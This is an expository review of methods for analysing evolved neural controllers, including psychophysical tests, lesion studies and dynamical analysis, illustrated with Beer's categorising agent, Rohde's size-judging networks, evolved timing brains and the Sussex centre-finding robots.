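# How evolved neural controllers are analysed: psychophysics, lesions and dynamical systems analysis

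## Evolved controllers and why they have to be analysed

An evolved controller is a neural network that steers a robot or simulated agent and whose parameters are set by artificial evolution. A computer program tries many networks, keeps the ones that behave best, copies them with small random changes and tries again. The experimenter chooses the body, the sensors, the task and a rule for scoring performance, but nobody designs how the finished network works. The result is a list of numbers that produces the behaviour. Researchers have evolved controllers for simulated robots since the early 1990s and still do. *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025), for instance, describes five runs of evolution in a two-dimensional racing game with inertia and gravity. In all five, agents could complete a circuit within 430 generations.

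To find out how such a network does its job, researchers study it much as biologists study an animal. They have three main methods. In psychophysics, they vary a stimulus in a controlled way and measure the response to find out which features of the world the behaviour depends on. In lesion studies, they remove or silence a neuron or a connection and observe what goes wrong, which gives evidence about which parts the behaviour needs. In dynamical systems analysis, they use mathematics to study how the network's state changes over time, often together with the body and the surroundings, to find out how the behaviour arises from moment to moment.

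### How a genetic algorithm produces a controller

The search program is usually a genetic algorithm, which borrows inheritance, mutation and selection from biology. Ruppin's (2001) review for neuroscientists, *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, describes a typical experiment in which simulated agents look for food on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The grid has 250 items of poison scattered all over it, while its 30 items of food lie only in a 10-by-11-cell zone in one corner. An agent senses the cell it stands on and the three cells ahead, but these four probes cannot tell food from poison. A fifth probe, which works like smell, can do so only for the cell underneath the agent.

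The first generation consists of 100 agents with random connection weights. Each spends 150 time steps in its own freshly filled grid, and at each step it can move forward, turn or try to eat. Its fitness is the food it has eaten minus the poison. The program then draws 50 pairs of parents at random, with probability proportional to fitness, and each pair produces two offspring. With a probability of 0.35, the program swaps a section between the parents' lists of weights. It then changes 2% of the weights by a random amount between −0.6 and +0.6. The 100 offspring replace their parents and the cycle starts again. Random networks score slightly below zero on average; scores then rise until they level off, and a run lasts 10,000 to 30,000 generations. A network of *N* neurons, five of them sensory, has *N*(*N* − 5) weights in this set-up, so for the 15 to 50 neurons that Ruppin describes, evolution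 produces a list of 150 to 2,250 numbers.

Other groups change nearly every step of this procedure. At the University of Sussex, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved a simulated robot that had to reach the middle of a circular room and stay there. They fixed all the weights at the same value and let evolution choose which neurons to connect, how many extra neurons to add and where the robot's two light sensors pointed. Each of the 60 robots in a generation had eight trials from random starting positions, and its fitness was its worst score. They used the worst score rather than the average because Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, had compared the two and found that selecting on the average gave a better average but left robots that sometimes failed badly.

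### The equation of a continuous-time recurrent neural network

Much of the work on how evolved controllers function concerns one type of network, the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that the connections can form loops, so that a neuron's activity can come back to affect it later. "Continuous-time" means that the neurons change smoothly, according to differential equations, instead of jumping from one value to the next at each tick of a clock. For neuron *i* in a network of *N* neurons the equation is

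$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the neuron's state, a single number that loosely corresponds to the voltage of a nerve cell, and $ds_i/dt$ is the rate at which it changes. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the state changes. The term $-s_i$ pulls the state back towards zero. If nothing else acted on the neuron, its state would shrink to about 37% of its value in one time constant.

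The sum is the total input from other neurons. Each neuron *j* has an output between 0 and 1, which the logistic function $\sigma$ computes from its state. The bias $\theta_j$ shifts the point at which the neuron switches on. The neuron's output is one half when $s_j = -\theta_j$, so a neuron with a strongly negative bias needs a lot of excitation to switch on. The gain $g_j$ sets how abruptly it switches. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*; positive weights excite and negative weights inhibit. $I_i$ is input from outside the network, such as a sensor signal.

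Because a neuron's state takes time to change, its response depends on its recent history as well as its present input. A CTRNN with enough neurons can approximate any smooth dynamical system, so the form of the equation puts almost no limit on what a particular network might be doing. That depends on the parameter values evolution has given it.

### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

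The running example is a small agent, chosen because few evolved controllers have been examined so thoroughly. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) evolved a CTRNN to steer a simulated circular body, 30 units across, that can only move left and right. Objects fall towards it at a constant speed of 3 units per unit of time, starting up to 50 units to either side. Each object is either a circle with a diameter of 30 or a diamond with sides of 30, about 42 units wide. The agent has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds.

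The agent's eye has seven distance-sensing rays that fan out over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input that grows as the object gets closer; otherwise it receives none. Each sensory neuron connects to all five interneurons, which connect to one another, to themselves and to two motor neurons. The agent's horizontal speed is five times the difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons. The network has 14 neurons and 70 connections, but Beer made its left and right halves mirror images, so only 36 of the weights are independent.

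Evolution set the weights, biases and time constants, and one gain shared by all the sensory neurons. Each candidate network ran 24 trials with evenly spaced starting positions. Each trial ended when the object reached the agent's height, and the program then measured *d*, the horizontal distance between them. The score was 1 − |*d*| for a circle and |*d*| for a diamond, and fitness was the mean over the 24 trials. For the scores to come out as percentages, *d* has to run from 0 to 1. This rule does not include shape, corners or width, or how the agent should tell the objects apart.

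Beer ran 14 such experiments with small variations, and seven produced agents that scored above 90%. The best reached 99.83% on the 24 evaluation trials after 80 generations. On 10,000 trials with random starting positions it scored 97.08%, and part of the shortfall came from circles that started between the positions used during evolution. The agent scans an object from side to side before catching or avoiding it, a strategy that Beer did not specify.

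### Why a good score and a list of weights are not enough

Harvey and colleagues turned to evolution because they thought robot control systems were becoming too hard to design by hand, as the number of possible interactions between parts grows faster than the number of parts. They also wrote that for an evolved recurrent network "it may not be necessary to analyse how it works", so long as one can judge its behaviour.

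A fitness score describes a controller's performance only under the conditions tested. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) starts from the observation that even minor changes in the environment can make an evolved controller fail, forcing researchers to evolve it again from scratch. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) tests controllers for simulated animals at ages that were not used to select them. In one task, the animals had to move towards a light. One controller came from HyperNEAT, an algorithm that evolves a compact rule for generating a network's weights from the positions of its neurons. With a spatial layout of neurons called Fish, it behaved fairly sensibly at an early age but moved away from the light at later ages. More trials would expose such failures but not explain them. Researchers who study evolved agents to learn how behaviour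 can arise from a nervous system would need to understand the mechanism even if the controller never failed.

The mechanism is hard to read off the weights, partly because, as Ruppin points out, selection acts on behaviour and never on circuitry. An engineer who builds a circle detector puts it in a known place and labels it, but a genetic algorithm keeps any set of parameters that scores well, whether or not the network divides into parts with separate functions.

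Useless parts also survive in evolved networks. Harvey and colleagues compared one of their networks to a bowl of spaghetti, and thought it was probably tangled because their fitness rule did not penalise unnecessary links. Cliff and colleagues had to remove vestigial structures before they could make sense of a network. These parts had been useful, or at least harmless, in earlier generations and remained after newer parts took over their function. The same thing happens with current methods such as *MorphoNAS* (2025), which grows networks by a simulated embryonic process and evolves them to balance a pole on a moving cart. Networks of more than 90 neurons evolved in 89% of the populations, and most of the compact solutions appeared only when the fitness rule penalised size.

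A part that looks useless may still matter, though. In Beer's agent, the middle interneuron has a high threshold, inhibits itself and gets mostly inhibition from the sensors, so from the wiring diagram one would expect it to stay off and do nothing. It has only one small effect, at one point in the behaviour, but the agent catches noticeably fewer circles without it. Labels can also mislead. In one Sussex robot, a neuron that began as the input for a touch sensor ended up processing vision.

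The last difficulty, which would remain even in a network with no spare parts, is that the weights alone do not show when a sensor will be active. Beer's agent moves in response to its sensors, and each movement changes which rays the object crosses, which changes the next movement. A large weight from a sensor to an interneuron means that the sensor strongly affects the interneuron when active, but whether the sensor is active when that effect would matter depends on where the agent has already moved.

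### What a simulated agent offers, and what it cannot

Despite these difficulties, the analyst has advantages that Ruppin sums up as full control of the environment and complete knowledge of the network. A biologist typically records a small sample of an animal's neurons, cannot return the animal to exactly the same state for a second trial, and often cannot reverse a lesion. The analyst of a simulated agent can record every neuron at every time step, rerun a trial from an identical start, and cut a single connection halfway through a trial and restore it afterwards. Noise comes from a random number generator, so the analyst can replay the same noise or switch it off. Switching it off can change how the agent behaves, however. The robots of Harvey and colleagues started from rest, and internal noise let the fitter networks settle into a useful initial state.

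An evolved agent can be hard to understand even when every part of it can be inspected. A full description of Beer's agent and its falling object needs 16 variables, one for each neuron and two for the object's relative position, and nobody can visualise a 16-dimensional space directly. Ruppin describes even small, fully transparent agents as very difficult to analyse.

Beer justifies working on such a simple creature by analogy with physics. Galileo worked out the laws of motion by imagining frictionless planes, which do not exist, and friction could then be added to the theory as another force. Beer likewise wants "frictionless brains", with equally idealised bodies and environments. In 2003 Beer judged that experimenters could not study a real animal's nervous system, body and surroundings all at once, and that they also lacked the concepts and mathematics to make sense of the data. An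 idealised agent lets researchers develop those concepts and mathematics on a complete system.

Beer concedes that evolved agents have three drawbacks as models. They are unlikely ever to make specific quantitative predictions that animal experiments could test. The modeller makes many subjective choices (the task, the body, the evolutionary algorithm), and each introduces its own bias. Many details of the analysis will depend on those choices, so the relevance of those details to any real nervous system is doubtful. Beer answers that the aim is conceptual clarity and that one learns which choices were wrong by working through their consequences. That seems reasonable for the first two points, but it is weaker on the third, because one cannot tell from a single agent which of its details are accidents.

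Critics have focused on this point. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, agrees that the roboticist Barbara Webb makes a strong case for modelling specific animals instead of invented ones, but holds that models can be biologically relevant in many other ways. The commentary *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* sides with Webb. It argues that when something is known about the real mechanism, a researcher who models an invented one can check only whether the model behaves correctly, and gives up the evidence about how living systems produce that behaviour. Beer has not abandoned the approach. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024), in *Milking a spherical cow*, discuss the prospects of "toy" models in neuroscience and point out that such models were central to the theoretical development of physics.

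Ruppin considers a related objection, that evolution can take many paths, so findings from an artificial agent may reveal nothing important about animals. Part of the reply is that evolved agents can be used to test methods of analysis, and they are much easier to defend on this ground. If a method is meant to predict the effects of a lesion, researchers can make the lesion in the simulation and check the prediction, and it makes little difference whether the network resembles any animal's. However, tests on a small network cannot show whether the method will still work on a large one, which Ruppin already saw as an open problem when evolved networks had a few dozen neurons. Researchers now apply dynamical analysis to other kinds of network. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) applies it to agents that evolved to navigate random mazes while seeing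 only the nine cells around them, and to agents trained by other means on visual control tasks.

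## Testing an evolved agent with controlled stimuli

Beer's agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, but its score does not show which feature of the objects it responds to. It could be corners, width, how far the object sticks out towards the agent, or some feature with no everyday name. Psychophysics can separate these possibilities. It suits simulated agents well because the experimenter can present any object that a formula can describe, thousands of times, and an agent with fixed weights does not get tired or learn from the test.

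### The boundary between circles and diamonds

Beer chose the task as a simple case of categorical perception, the sorting of continuously varying signals into distinct classes. In speech, the standard example, a sound can vary smoothly from one consonant to another, but listeners hear either one or the other. Researchers test for categorical perception by measuring whether the subject divides a continuous range of stimuli into separate classes (labelling) and whether it tells apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a class boundary better than two on the same side (discrimination).

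Both measurements need a continuous range of stimuli, so Beer blended the two shapes. Let *R*(φ) be the distance from the centre of a shape to its edge in the direction φ. For the circle this is always 15. For the diamond it runs from 15 at the middle of each side to about 21.2 at each corner. A hybrid object is a weighted average of the two:

$$R_H(\varphi;\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,R_C(\varphi) + \alpha\,R_D(\varphi)$$

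The object is a circle when α = 0 and a diamond when α = 1. The agent encountered no intermediate shapes while it was evolving.

For each value of α, Beer dropped the object 1,000 times from random horizontal positions up to 50 units to either side, and averaged the catch score, which is high when the object ends up close to the agent's centre. The labelling curve was S-shaped. The agent mostly caught objects with α below about 0.3 and mostly avoided those above. To measure discrimination, Beer plotted the average difference in catch score between objects whose α differed by 0.1. This curve was bell-shaped and also peaked near 0.3, so the agent passed both tests.

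The second test, which measures discrimination, adds less than it may seem to. An experimenter can ask a human listener to identify a sound and, separately, to judge whether two sounds are the same. The agent can only catch or avoid, so the labelling and discrimination curves both come from the same kind of score, and discrimination will tend to peak wherever the labelling curve is steep.

Both curves also showed the agent catching objects again near α = 0.85, where they are almost diamonds, with a much weaker return of catching near 0.6. Beer did not find this surprising, since evolution had scored the agent only on the two end points and its behaviour on the shapes in between was a by-product. The cause turned out to lie in the joint dynamics of the agent and the falling object. Someone who had tested only a few shapes could easily have missed this renewed catching and reported a clean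 boundary.

Averaging over starting positions also hides where the agent fails. It scores 97.08% on random trials, but the model has no noise, so a given starting position always leads to the same result, and the failures cluster at certain positions. Circles produce two valleys of poor performance, one on either side of the centre, along with very narrow spikes close to the centreline. Diamonds also produce narrow spikes there. The agent cannot avoid catching a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because the object, the body and the network are all symmetrical and nothing can push the agent to one side.

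Beer plotted the catch score against both starting position and α, and found that the boundary varies with starting position. As α increases, the agent first begins to avoid objects that start near the centre or far to the sides, then those that start about 20 units out, and finally those at intermediate distances. The figure of 0.3 is therefore an average over several boundaries. The catching near 0.85 disappears in much the same order.

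### The feature that matters

A boundary at α = 0.3 does not show which feature the agent uses, because several features change together as α changes. As the object goes from circle to diamond, it becomes wider, grows corners and extends further down towards the agent. α was a convenient scale for Beer, but the agent need not be sensitive to α itself.

To separate the features, Beer first looked at corners. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only in the diamond's four corners. The agent looks up from below and can see only three of them. Beer tested all eight combinations of these three corners. The agent caught only the objects that had neither a left nor a right corner and moved away from the rest. The bottom corner made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width.

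Beer then varied the width from 30 (the circle's width) to 42.4 (the diamond's) in horizontal lines, wedges, diamonds, hybrids and ellipses of different heights. The labelling curves all had roughly the same form. The boundary fell at a mean width of 33.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 between types of object, and the unexpected second peak fell at a mean of 40.3 (SD 1.0). These figures fit the earlier results. A hybrid with α = 0.3 is about 33.7 units wide, one with α = 0.85 is about 40.6, and a circle with one side corner is about 36.2, which is well past the boundary.

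The horizontal line is the most informative of these objects because it has width and almost nothing else. However, the boundary shifted slightly but consistently from one type of object to another, which Beer took as a sign that the agent is also somewhat sensitive to how far an object protrudes towards it. The agent also has no sensor for width. The experiments establish that width predicts the agent's behaviour across a varied set of shapes, but they don't establish whether any neuron's activity follows width.

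### When the decision happens

To find out when during the fall the agent commits to a response, Beer also swapped the object partway down, turning a circle into a diamond or a diamond into a circle, and checked whether the agent carried on as before. If it still caught a circle that had just become a diamond, it had apparently already committed to catching.

Beer ran the test from twelve starting positions, and the curves jumped up and down several times as the swap came later. A single moment of decision would have produced only one change, because swaps before it would alter the outcome and swaps after it would not. With a circle, the agent seems uncommitted while it first centres the object, then largely committed to catching during its first scan. It is uncommitted again during the later scans, except when it reverses direction, and becomes largely committed for good only around the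 final reversal, near time 38. With a diamond, it is fairly committed to avoidance by the time it pauses, near time 27, though it still wavers during the last scan. Beer concluded that the agent repeatedly makes and unmakes the decision, and that it makes little sense to speak of a decision before the movement that expresses it.

The repeated jumps are good evidence against a single moment of decision. However, each high point on the curves may not mark a moment of commitment, because a swap puts the agent into combinations of position, internal state and shape that it would never otherwise meet. Beer showed how strangely the agent can respond in unusual conditions in another experiment, where he held objects still at fixed heights above it. At 175 units or more, the agent centred any object. Between 100 and 150 units it scanned back and forth, faster for diamonds than for circles. At 75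 it centred circles and moved away from diamonds, as expected, but at 50 it did the opposite. This reversal does no harm in a normal trial, because by then the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond. But if a circle turns into a diamond late in its fall and the agent catches it, the catch may reflect an earlier commitment or just the way the agent responds to a diamond at close range.

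*On the dynamics of active categorisation of different objects shape* (Tuci, Massera and Nolfi, 2009) reports a similar test, with a clearer result, on a CTRNN that controls a simulated arm and hand. The hand feels an object for 400 time steps, or four simulated seconds, and two output neurons have to signal whether it is a sphere or an ellipsoid. From one of its two starting positions, the best arm used only touch to tell them apart. Its movements made the touch readings from the two objects steadily more distinct over the first 200 steps. Some patterns of touch still occurred with both objects, so the arm had to combine readings over time.

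The researchers replaced the touch readings in ellipsoid trials with readings recorded from spheres, either from the start up to a chosen step or from a chosen step to the end. The arm still gave the right answer when the sphere readings filled the first 300 steps or fewer than the last 100. Longer replacements caused more errors. Tuci and colleagues distinguish a provisional judgement up to about step 250, a critical period up to about step 350, and a final phase in which the arm no longer changes its answer.

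The contrast with Beer's agent may come from the tasks as much as from the networks. The arm has separate neurons for its answer, and its score depended on their output during the last 20 steps. Beer's agent answers by moving, and can change its answer until the object lands. The swaps also differed, because the object still shifted in Beer's agent's field of view as the agent moved, while the recorded touch readings did not change with the arm's movements. Tuci and colleagues also report the swap in one direction only, with sphere readings in ellipsoid trials. An arm biased towards answering "ellipsoid" would therefore have looked harder to sway than it was.

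### Judging which of two objects is larger

Unlike Beer's agent, the networks in *Multisensory Perceptual Discrimination in Evolved Networks and Agents* (Rohde, 2010) evolved to take a psychological test, so that Rohde could analyse them in the same way as human subjects. The test was a two-alternative forced choice about which of two objects was larger. Each CTRNN received the two sizes as inputs, drawn at random between 1 and 2.5 and blurred by random noise at one of five levels. An output above one half counted as judging the first object larger.

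In pilot runs the networks were accurate but strongly biased towards one answer. Rohde therefore presented every pair in both orders, gave credit only when the network got both right, and reduced the fitness of networks that gave the same answer more than 75% of the time.

To test an evolved network, Rohde compared a standard object of size 1.75 with others between 0.3 and 1.7 times its size, repeating each comparison 20 times, in both orders and at every noise level. Plotting how often the network classifies one object as larger gives an S-shaped psychometric curve, which is summarised by two measures. The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the size at which the two answers are equally common, and its distance from true equality measures bias. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the change in size that takes the curve from 50% to 84%, and a smaller JND means finer judgement.

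Only seven of the 20 networks were good enough to use. In these, more noise increased the JND but did not change the PSE, as one would expect if noise makes judgements less precise without biasing them. Another seven had evolved a shortcut in which they looked at only one object and judged whether it was big. All sizes came from the same range, so a big object was usually the larger of the pair, and the shortcut reached a fitness of about 0.6 despite Rohde's precautions.

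These seven networks could also produce a good psychometric curve. When the standard is on the side that the network ignores, its answers depend only on the object that varies, so it appears to be comparing the two. When the standard is on the other side, the only input the network uses never changes, and its performance falls to chance or below. If Rohde had tested only one order, these networks would have appeared to judge relative size well.

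Rohde's main question was how networks combine two senses. When people judge size by sight and touch together, they are about as precise as statistics allows. If the errors of the two senses are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best possible combined judgement has

$$\sigma_{12}^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

so two equally good senses together reduce the spread of errors by about 29%. Rohde gave the networks a second input channel that carried the same information about size and ran evolution another 20 times. One network learned to handle every condition, and seven more managed if the standard was always on one side. None of the eight matched the formula. Some were less precise with both channels than with the better one alone. Others, including the fully successful network, were far more precise than the formula permits.

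Nothing can be better than optimal, so the comparison had to be wrong. In the single-channel trials, Rohde had filled the unused channel with strong noise, which seemed likely to be lowering the single-channel scores. Rohde removed the noise, expecting the scores to improve. In five of the eight networks, single-channel judgement broke down completely, because the networks had evolved to depend on the noise. In the other three, it became better than judgement with both channels, and the impossible precision disappeared. The networks had adapted to the single-channel condition as they had to Rohde's other stimuli, so it was not a neutral baseline. Rohde argues that models of human perception have a similar gap, since they do not specify what the unused sense contributes when a person uses only one.

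The bias penalty may also have had a side effect. Rohde evolved other agents that had to move to look at the two objects, and in 20 runs none learned to judge sizes reliably. Many looked at only one object. If it was small, they moved back and forth so that their output swung around the threshold, and their answer depended on when the trial ended. Rohde suspects that this behaviour evolved at least partly because an agent that sometimes answers at random is unlikely to give the same answer on more than 75% of trials.

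### Judging how long a tone lasts

The most detailed comparison with human listeners concerns time perception. In *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico*, Tehrani-Saleh (2021) used networks called Markov brains, whose neurons are either on or off. At each time step, logic gates compute the next pattern of activity from the current one, and evolution determines the gates and their connections. These brains had up to 16 neurons: one that was on whenever a tone sounded, one that gave the answer and up to 14 in between. Tehrani-Saleh published a journal version in 2024 with Devin McAuley, a psychologist who studies rhythm, and Christoph Adami.

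In each trial, a brain receives nine tones in a steady rhythm. One of the fifth to eighth tones is an "oddball" that is longer or shorter than the rest, and the brain has to indicate which. The standard tones lasted 5 to 12 time steps, in 16 rhythms, with 352 trials per generation. Tehrani-Saleh ran evolution 50 times for 2,000 generations. The best brains from each run scored 98.0% on average and became the 50 subjects of a psychophysical experiment.

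People's judgements of duration approximately follow Weber's law, which says that the JND grows in proportion to the standard. Tehrani-Saleh found that the brains' JND averaged about 6% of the standard, similar to the human figure, and concluded that they follow the law too. The dissertation's numbers fit the law rather loosely. For standards of 5 to 10 steps, the JND hardly grows, staying between about 0.3 and 0.5 of a step. For 11 and 12 steps, it jumps to between 0.65 and 0.9. As a share of the standard, it falls from 6.7% to 4.0% and then rises to 7.5%.

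It is also unclear whether this JND describes any individual brain. The gates are deterministic, so a brain always gives the same answer to the same trial. The smooth curves come from pooling 50 brains that make mistakes on different trials, whereas one person's curve is gradual because that person answers the same trial differently on different occasions. The brains also clearly differed from people in their errors at long durations. With the longest rhythm, the PSE for a 12-step standard was 13.8 steps, so the brains tended to call a 13-step tone shorter than the standard. People err in the opposite direction. Tehrani-Saleh suggests that this is because selection gives the brains a form of feedback that the human subjects did not have.

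The more interesting test used oddball tones that came early or late. Every tone had started on the beat during evolution, so this was new to the brains. They underestimated the length of early tones and overestimated that of late ones, and the error grew with the size of the shift. McAuley and a colleague had found the same pattern in human listeners. *What gets your attention?* (2024), a blog post about the study, explains that the people knew which tone to judge because it had a higher pitch. The brains had no such cue because their input was only a sequence of ons and offs.

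Tehrani-Saleh could then look for the cause in the sequence of states each brain went through. One idea was that unfamiliar timing pushes a brain into unfamiliar states, where it gives arbitrary answers. Early and late tones led to about 22 new states per brain, compared with about 70 in ordinary trials. But in 56,250 test trials, a brain gave a wrong answer from a new state only once.

The explanation that held up is that the brains judge a tone's length by when it ends relative to the rhythm. A steady rhythm drives a brain round a loop of states, usually once per beat. In one brain that Tehrani-Saleh describes, the standard tone lasts five steps, and a four-step oddball moves the brain out of its loop and onto a path that ends in the answer "shorter". A six-step oddball leaves it in the loop, which ends in the answer "longer", because at the sixth step the brain moves to the same next state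 whether or not the tone is still sounding. A six-step tone that starts two steps early ends at the same moment as a four-step tone that starts on the beat, so the brain wrongly judges it "shorter". For the typical brain, 69.5% of misjudgements ended in the same state as an on-time tone that finished at the same moment. If brains had ended at random in one of the states that give the same answer, the figure would have been about 7% for "shorter" and 2% for "longer".

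This makes sense because the start of the tone never varied while the brains evolved, so only the end carried information. Tehrani-Saleh proposes that human attention may likewise go to whatever part of a signal is hardest to predict. This differs from existing theories. In one, an internal clock starts and stops with the tone. In another, which McAuley's human experiment had supported, attention peaks when the rhythm leads the listener to expect a tone to begin.

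The explanation is convincing for the evolved brains but is still a hypothesis for people. People make similar errors, but this is weak evidence because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. The brains ignored the start of a tone because in 2,000 generations no tone had ever started off the beat, whereas no human listener has heard only tones that start on the beat. Tehrani-Saleh leaves open whether experiments on people could distinguish the new proposal from the older ones. The evolutionary half of the argument would be easier to test. If it is right, brains that evolve with irregular starting times should lose most of the distortion.

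### Beyond the conditions of evolution

Early and late tones are only slightly unfamiliar, so the errors they cause are easy to interpret. Researchers also make much larger changes to the conditions to find out where a controller stops working.

The controllers in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* must work with a network that grows as the simulated animal ages, in one case from 20 to 296 recurrent neurons. Some controllers evolved at only the youngest or only the oldest age, and others at 3, 5 or 15 ages. The researchers tested all of them at 11 ages, with 20 new trials at each. Controllers evolved at a single age generally failed at the others, but evolving at three ages was often enough for good performance across the whole range.

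The controllers failed in different ways. In a task that required the animal to turn and swim with moving stripes, one controller hardly responded to the stripes at an unfamiliar age and another often spun round. Both failures get a low score, so the researchers had to watch the movements to tell them apart. In preliminary runs, some controllers that had evolved without noise in their neurons did the tasks well, but a small disturbance sent their activity far off course. Ordinary trials did not reveal this fault. The researchers added noise during evolution to discourage it.

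Other evolved controllers cope well with novelty. Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2010), in *Active Categorical Perception of Object Shapes in a Simulated Anthropomorphic Robotic Arm*, report that their best arms could also tell spheres from ellipsoids in circumstances they had not met during evolution. This ability depends partly on how varied the conditions were during evolution. In *Neuromorphic Control for 3D Navigation in Minecraft Using Genetic Algorithms* (2026), a network evolved on one obstacle course learned a sequence of movements that suited only that course. After evolving on randomised courses, the network could handle kinds of obstacle and patterns of gaps that it had never met.

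*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) compares several controllers for a simulated rat, all trained to walk only on flat ground. The researchers then tested them on smooth bumps up to 4 cm high. A standard layered network trained by evolution strategies (ES) collapsed once the bumps were higher than about 1 cm. The same type of network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as the study's own design, which imitates the circuits of the spinal cord. The lack of varied terrain in training cannot alone explain the collapse, since all three had trained only on flat ground.

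One reason for such differences is that very different controllers can earn the same score in training. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent trained with rewards to follow an odour plume to its source. The researchers gradually altered the network's weights while holding its reward constant, and produced a controller that searched differently. They then tested both controllers with a sudden 45-degree change of wind, a plume at a tenth of its usual density, and noisy wind. The altered controller did better than the original in all three tests.

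Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when several change together. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of controllers for simulated bodies on a grid of 15 by 15 conditions. Two physical properties, such as friction and mass, each varied from 0.1 to 4.5 times the normal value, and training had gone no higher than 3 times. On most tasks the controllers still did well when one property went past that limit, but their performance dropped significantly when both did. These controllers learned by reinforcement, but evolved ones could fail in the same way. Complete grids soon become impractical as properties are added, because fifteen values of two properties make 225 conditions, and fifteen values of four make 50,625. Beer's plot of shape against starting position was a grid of this kind, covering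 two of the many properties that a falling object can have.

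## When the same behaviour or activity comes from different mechanisms

Beer's agent behaves as if it measured width, but the tests do not establish that it does. It is easy to slip from "it behaves as if it computed X" to "it computes X". Researchers can make the same slip with a single neuron, when it fires as if it signalled the agent's location and they conclude that it does. To say that a network computes X is to say that something inside it varies with X and that the behaviour depends on it. Written out, the argument is:

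1. Under the conditions tested, the agent behaves (or the neuron fires) as it would if the network computed X.
2. No other mechanism that could plausibly have evolved would give the same results under those conditions.
3. Therefore the network computes X.

Tests and recordings support the first premise. The second usually goes unstated, and it is risky for evolved controllers. Evolution often takes place in a single environment where many quantities vary together, so a network can score well by using any of them. Repeating a test in that environment adds support only to the first premise. Recordings from a single neuron have a further problem, because the neuron's activity may follow X closely while the rest of the network hardly uses that activity. Researchers have measured this mismatch by lesioning many parts at once.

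### Two robots that find the centre of a room

Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, examined two controllers, C1 and C2, from the Sussex experiments in a circular room with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. They were the best controllers from the two most successful of eight separate populations. Both took the robot smoothly from the edge of the room to the centre. C1 then spun on the spot, while C2, which drove backwards, went round in tight circles.

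The neurons in these networks are simpler than those of a CTRNN. Each one adds up its excitatory inputs and a little random noise, and its output grows with the total up to a maximum of 1. If its excitatory input is high enough, it also sends a veto along its inhibitory connections, and a neuron that receives a veto has no excitatory output.

C1 has 15 neurons, and its wiring diagram gave little idea of how it worked. Cliff and colleagues first deleted neuron 0, which could not affect the robot's behaviour because it had no outgoing connections. They then recorded every remaining neuron during a run, together with the light readings, the wheels and the robot's movements. They dropped the neurons that stayed largely inactive and those that only turned the robot after it touched a wall, which left 11. A follow-up paper, *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution* (Cliff,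 Harvey and Husbands, 1993), adds that after deleting a part, the analyst has to check that the robot still performs as before.

The recordings were still hard to read, because noise obscured how one neuron's activity followed another's. Cliff and colleagues therefore switched off the noise inside the neurons. The robot did about as well without it, and its route now fell into three clear phases: a tight turn, a wider turn in the opposite direction that took it to the centre, and the spin. Finally, they redrew the diagram according to what each neuron did in these phases, regardless of whether it had started out as an input, hidden or output neuron.

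At the start of a run, C1's sensors receive a fair amount of light. This excites neuron 2, which vetoes neuron 12, and neuron 11 drives the robot in a tight turn towards the dark wall. As the light level falls, neuron 2 becomes inactive and stops vetoing neuron 12, which then excites neurons 13 and 14. The robot swings back the other way, the light level rises, and neuron 2 vetoes neuron 12 again. Neuron 14 stops, but neuron 13 stays active because it excites itself. With neurons 11 and 13 both active, the robot makes a wide turn towards the centre. There its sensors take in more of the dark walls, so the light level falls again, neuron 2 becomes inactive, and neurons 12 and 14 become active. With neurons 11 to 14 all active, the robot spins.

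Cliff and colleagues describe neuron 2 as a switch between approaching and spinning. The neuron responds to light, and it goes quiet both when the robot reaches the centre and when it faces the wall near the start of its run. They note that the robot's swing away from the wall is in effect a very brief spin. Someone who had recorded the neuron only near the centre might have mistaken it for a centre detector. Low light is a useful sign of the centre only because of the way the robot moves.

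This account simplifies the evolved robot's behaviour. With the noise on, neuron 13 can switch on or off at random, so the robot may alternate between tight and wide turns several times on its way, although neuron 2 still acts as the switch.

The same techniques showed that C2 works very differently from C1. Its sensors point 60 degrees to either side of straight ahead, against 6 degrees for C1. The left sensor feeds neuron 6, which can affect other neurons only through vetoes, and its input was never high enough to produce one in the recorded runs. Cliff and colleagues therefore removed neuron 6 and concluded that C2 steers with one eye. They also found some doubled connections, and neurons that only relay the signal of one other neuron, at half strength and with an extra delay. Evolution could not vary the connection weights in these experiments, but this wiring had the same effect as weights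 of 2 and 0.5.

Neuron 1 is the crucial part of the simplified network. When the right eye receives enough light, neuron 1 vetoes neuron 15 and the robot goes into a tight turn. Away from the centre, the turn soon reduces the light and the veto ends, so the robot travels in a straight line broken by short bursts of turning. The light stays high enough for the turn to continue only near the centre. C1 starts its final spin when the light drops, whereas C2 keeps circling because the light stays high.

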